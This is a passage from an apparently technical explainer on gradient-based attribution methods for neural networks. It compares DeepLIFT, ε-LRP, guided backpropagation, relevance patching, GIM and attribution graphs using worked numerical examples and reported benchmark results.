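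$$\frac{\phi(z)-\phi(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}$$

which is the average slope between the baseline and the actual input. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), a survey, compares these coefficients to partial derivatives over finite differences, and a similar chain rule combines them. Weighted sums keep their ordinary weights.

For the earlier saturated function, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with a baseline of 0, the input to the ReLU is 1 at the baseline and −1 at $x = 2$, so the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. Its derivative at −1 is 0, but the Rescale rule uses (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 1/2 instead. The path from $x$ to the output then has a weight of −1 × 1/2 × −1 = 1/2, and multiplying this by the change in $x$, 2, gives a score of 1. This score equals the whole difference in output and matches the integrated gradients score, but computing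 it takes only one backward pass.

### One formula for three methods

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that both methods are versions of Bauer's formula. In a network made of weighted sums and non-linear functions, a path's weight is the product of the weights $w$ and the derivatives $\phi'(z)$ along it. They replace each $\phi'(z)$ with a coefficient $g(z)$:

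$$\frac{\partial^g F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_p \Big(\prod_{p} w\Big)\Big(\prod_{p} g(z)\Big)$$

Multiplying the result by the input, or by its difference from the baseline, gives the score. Only the choice of $g$ and the final multiplier distinguish the methods:

| Method | Coefficient $g(z)$ | Final multiplier | Score of $x$ in the saturated example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $\phi'(z)$ | $x$ | 0 |
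| ε-LRP | $\phi(z)/z$ | $x$ | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | $(\phi(z)-\phi(\bar z))/(z-\bar z)$ | $x - x'$ | 1 |

The ratio $\phi(z)/z$ comes from the LRP rule. A neuron's relevance is its activation $\phi(z_j)$ times some coefficient, and the rule divides by $z_j$ when it passes the relevance on. Anyone with a standard deep-learning library can therefore compute ε-LRP in a few lines of code by replacing the library's derivative for each non-linear function with this ratio.

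If ReLUs are the only non-linear functions, ε-LRP equals gradient × input (ignoring the small $\epsilon$), because the ratio $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)/z$ and the derivative of ReLU are both 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. LRP therefore doesn't help with saturation in such a network, as the table shows. *Not Just a Black Box* states the result for all piecewise linear functions, which is too broad. For example, a ReLU capped at 1 has a ratio of 1/2 at $z = 2$ but a derivative of 0. ε-LRP also equals DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero if the network has no biases and $\phi(0) = 0$.

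The ratio $\phi(z)/z$ becomes very large near $z = 0$ when $\phi(0)$ is not zero. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 at $z = 0.01$, so ε-LRP multiplies by about 50 instead of by the derivative, which is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful scores for networks with sigmoids, and they suspect that these large coefficients concentrated the scores on a few features.

Ancona and colleagues also tested the methods by setting random groups of features to zero and comparing the change in output with the sum of the features' scores. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients usually gave very similar scores, so DeepLIFT can often replace integrated gradients and takes less computation. Setting each feature to zero separately was best at identifying the few most important features, but became less accurate as the groups grew. They proved that none of the methods can be exact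 for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly.

DeepLIFT fails when a network multiplies activations together, as LSTMs and transformers do. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at (3, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0), the Rescale coefficients are 2/3 and 1. If the backward pass uses the ordinary derivatives for the product, which are both 2, each input gets a score of 4. The scores add up to 8, but the output is only 4 above its baseline value.

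### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014, changes only what happens at a ReLU. If $\bar h$ is the running total at the ReLU's output, the total at its input becomes

$$\bar z = \begin{cases}\bar h & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } \bar h > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient back through a ReLU whenever the ReLU's input is positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient itself to be positive. This removes signals that would lower the output, which makes pictures cleaner but can also remove influences that matter. For example, the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a gradient of 1 at $x = 0.5$. But the gradient arriving at the ReLU's output is −1, so guided backpropagation replaces it with 0 and assigns $x$ an attribution of 0. The attribution is also 0 at every other value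 of $x$, although $x$ is the only input.

This method doesn't fit Ancona and colleagues' formula, because its coefficient depends on the total arriving from later layers as well as on $z$. Suppose two paths of weight 2 and −3 lead from a ReLU to the output. Their total is −1, so the method discards both paths, including the positive one. If the second weight were −1, the total would be 1 and the method would keep both. The score therefore can't be simply interpreted as a slope between two inputs, which may partly explain why the method did badly in the weight-scrambling tests.

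### One function, two explanations

Networks that compute the same function have the same gradient with respect to their inputs, but changing the derivatives in the backward pass usually removes this guarantee. For example, we can write the sigmoid $\sigma(x)$ as $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(x/2)$. At $x = 2$, both forms have an output of 0.88 and a gradient × input of 0.21. But ε-LRP gives $x$ a score of 0.88 in the first form and 0.38 in the second, where it assigns the remaining 0.5 to the bias.

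DeepLIFT has the same problem. The two networks below, adapted from an example by Sundararajan and colleagues, have the same output whenever $y$ is not negative. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), their scores differ:

| Network | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 - y)$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - y)$ | 2 | −1 |

In the first network, the single ReLU has a coefficient of 1/2. In the second, the inner ReLU has a coefficient of 2/3 and the outer one has a coefficient of 1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

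This dependence is defensible if the goal is to learn how a network works, because two networks may reach the same answers by different steps, and explanations of those steps should then differ. The argument is convincing for scores of internal components, since two networks may not have the same components. Ordinary gradients inside a network also depend on its implementation, as the example of a rescaled query and key showed.

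It is much weaker for scores of inputs. Any experiment that changes only $x$ and $y$ has the same result in both networks, so if the scores are supposed to predict that result, at most one of the two lists can be right. The scores 2 and −1 also depend on the mechanism without revealing that the second network has an extra ReLU.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from LRP and call the result relevance patching, which needs no extra passes. They use these rules:

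- In a normalisation layer, treat the divisor as a constant.
- In a smooth activation function such as GELU, which multiplies $z$ by a factor $\Phi(z)$ between 0 and 1, treat $\Phi(z)$ as a constant. The coefficient is then $\phi(z)/z$, as in ε-LRP.
- Where two activations multiply each other in a gated MLP, halve the derivatives.
- In weighted sums, keep the ordinary weights.

The first rule addresses the error that Nanda found in the residual stream. In the earlier example, where a patch changes (10, 0) to (0, 10), the gradient predicts an output of (1, 1). Fixing the divisor at 10, the original vector's length, gives the correct prediction, (0, 1). But if the patch changed the vector to (0, 20), the prediction would be (0, 2), while the true output would still be (0, 1).

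The rule for activation functions also improves the estimates for some patches and worsens them for others. At $z = 1$, GELU outputs 0.84, its derivative is 1.08, and the LRP coefficient is 0.84. Patching $z$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.84, exactly as the LRP coefficient predicts, but patching it to 2 raises the output by 1.11, which is much closer to the gradient's prediction of 1.08. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether the rule is better for the patches they actually make.

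Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the names task. The table gives the correlation with the measured effects, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching:

| Patched activation | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753, 0.968 | 0.740, 0.853 | 0.391, 0.769 | 0.230, 0.549 |
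| Attention outputs | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.395, 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.471, 0.622 |

The largest gain in the study was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models, and did worse only for GPT-2 Small's attention outputs. Gains for attention outputs were usually small. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, even the improved correlations were modest.

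This is strong evidence that the rules help on this task, especially for MLPs and the residual stream. It doesn't show that the estimates have the right size, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. The prompts also came from only three similar templates. In a separate test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, relevance patching found circuits of sparse features about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using less computation. However, users have to choose suitable rules for each architecture, which the ordinary gradient doesn't require.

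Li and Subramani found that relevance patching and EAP-IG ranked components quite differently on the same examples, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. With relevance patching, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With EAP-IG, the difference was 0.7 points. The relevance-patching circuits were somewhat more task-specific, though still not very specific.

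### Redundant attention and the modified softmax gradient

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) change the derivative of the attention softmax because of a problem they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we remove the first position's attention score (the number that goes into the softmax), the second position's weight rises to 1 and the output is still 1. The output also stays at 1 if we remove only the second score, and it falls only if we remove both.

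The derivative with respect to a single score is nearly zero for the same reason. If $s_k$ is the weight of position $k$ and $g_k$ is the derivative of the metric $M$ with respect to that weight, the derivative with respect to score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Raising one score takes weight from the other positions. If those positions supply the same information, $g_j - g_k$ is zero and nothing changes. Positions with different information contribute little to the sum if their weights $s_k$ are tiny.

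Edin and colleagues recompute the softmax in the backward pass after dividing the scores by a temperature of 2, and leave the forward pass unchanged. Dividing the scores spreads the weights more evenly, so positions with different information count for more. For example, halving scores of 6, 6 and 0 raises the third position's weight from 0.0012 to 0.024. With the values above, the product of weights that determines the first score's derivative rises from about 0.0006 to 0.012. Setting one of the original scores of 6 to 0 would lower the head's output by 0.001, while setting both to 0 would lower it by 0.33. The modified derivative is meant to reflect the effect of changing both.

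The change in temperature is a heuristic that Edin and colleagues chose by experiment, and it measures something different from ordinary patching. They compare the situation to a firing squad in which either soldier's shot would kill the prisoner. If one soldier is stopped, the prisoner still dies, but it would be odd to conclude that neither soldier was responsible. But someone who plans to patch one attention score in a case like this needs to know that the effect will be close to zero. This difference may help explain why Zhang and Wang found the method less accurate than attribution patching for individual heads.

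The full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also treats the normalisation divisor as a constant and halves the derivatives of products. Halving makes sense if both factors depend on what we remove. With an input of 3, a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, the product is 180. Removing the input therefore lowers the product by 180, but gradient × input gives 360, and halving corrects this. If a component affects only the query, removing the query also lowers the product by 180, but the halved estimate is 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse in such cases.

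On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. This score measures how well a circuit does the task, and it can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. GIM and EAP-IG were about equal on a second measure, which tracks how closely a circuit's behavior matches the full model's.

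Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average. Yet the softmax change seems to contribute less to GIM's success than the other two changes. In a test that removed the highest-scoring words from BoolQ questions, GIM scored 0.59 on Gemma-2-2B. The score fell to 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the fixed normalisation and 0.09 without halving. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, leaving out the softmax change improved 10 of 12 scores, some only slightly.

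### An exact decomposition at one input

Instead of adjusting the softmax derivative, we can set it to zero by treating the attention weights as constants. If we also fix the normalisation divisors and the non-linear part of each activation function, only weighted sums remain. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this for several families of language models. He computes the Jacobian $J_i^+$ of the final vector $y$ with respect to each token's embedding $x_i$, with these quantities held fixed, and calls it the detached Jacobian. For models without biases, it reproduces the final vector almost exactly:

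$$y = \sum_i J_i^+\, x_i$$

Golden found that the detached Jacobian reproduced the model's output with a relative error of around one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output. Golden also found that a few directions accounted for most of what each detached Jacobian did, and that some of these directions corresponded to sensible words. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words included "most", the model's next word.

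The reconstruction is exact only at the input where Golden computes the Jacobian. For the Swish function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, at $x = 2$, the sigmoid factor is 0.881. Treating it as a fixed coefficient gives the correct output at that point, 0.881 × 2 = 1.762. At $x = 3$, the same coefficient gives 2.64, but the true output is 2.86. Even when $x$ rises only from 2 to 2.1, the coefficient predicts an increase of 0.088, whereas the output increases by 0.109, as the ordinary derivative predicts. Golden acknowledges that the reconstruction doesn't hold in the neighbourhood of the input, so "locally linear" is a misleading description. The term does fit a ReLU network without biases, which is linear near almost every input.

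Exactness also doesn't show that credit is assigned correctly. For $xy$ at (3, 2), we can fix $y$ at 2 and give all the credit to $x$, or fix $x$ at 3 and give it all to $y$. Both decompositions are exact. Golden makes a similar choice in Llama's MLPs, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. He fixes one factor and differentiates the other, but a different choice could reproduce the output equally well with different matrices. To find out which decomposition is more useful, we have to change something and test how well each one predicts the result.

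### Attribution graphs and the problem of attention

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace connections between sparse features while holding attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from features, few of which are active on any one prompt. For each prompt, they add error terms to correct the remaining differences. The strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the derivative of the later feature's input with respect to that activation. Because everything between the features is linear, the connections into a feature add up exactly to its input.

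With the error terms, this replacement model has the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it may still use different mechanisms, so they treat the graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature. When they made the same changes in both models, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged considerably over further layers, especially in magnitude.

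These tests support many of the connections in the graphs, but they can't show connections that the graphs leave out. Fixing the attention weights keeps the gradient through the values but removes the gradient through the queries and keys. In Du and colleagues' test on BERT, 76% of the subject's gradient in the last layer went through keys, and a method with fixed attention would miss that part.

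For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph connected the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction of "Sally", but didn't show why the model attended to that word. In simpler models, an attention head finds the name because it follows an earlier "Aunt", which matches the current word. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which the lack of an explanation for attention made the graphs essentially useless.

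The missing paths through the attention scores are difficult to add because each score is a product of a query and a key, so the credit belongs to pairs of features, one at each position. With about 100 active features per position, there are about 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions, and several heads may contribute.
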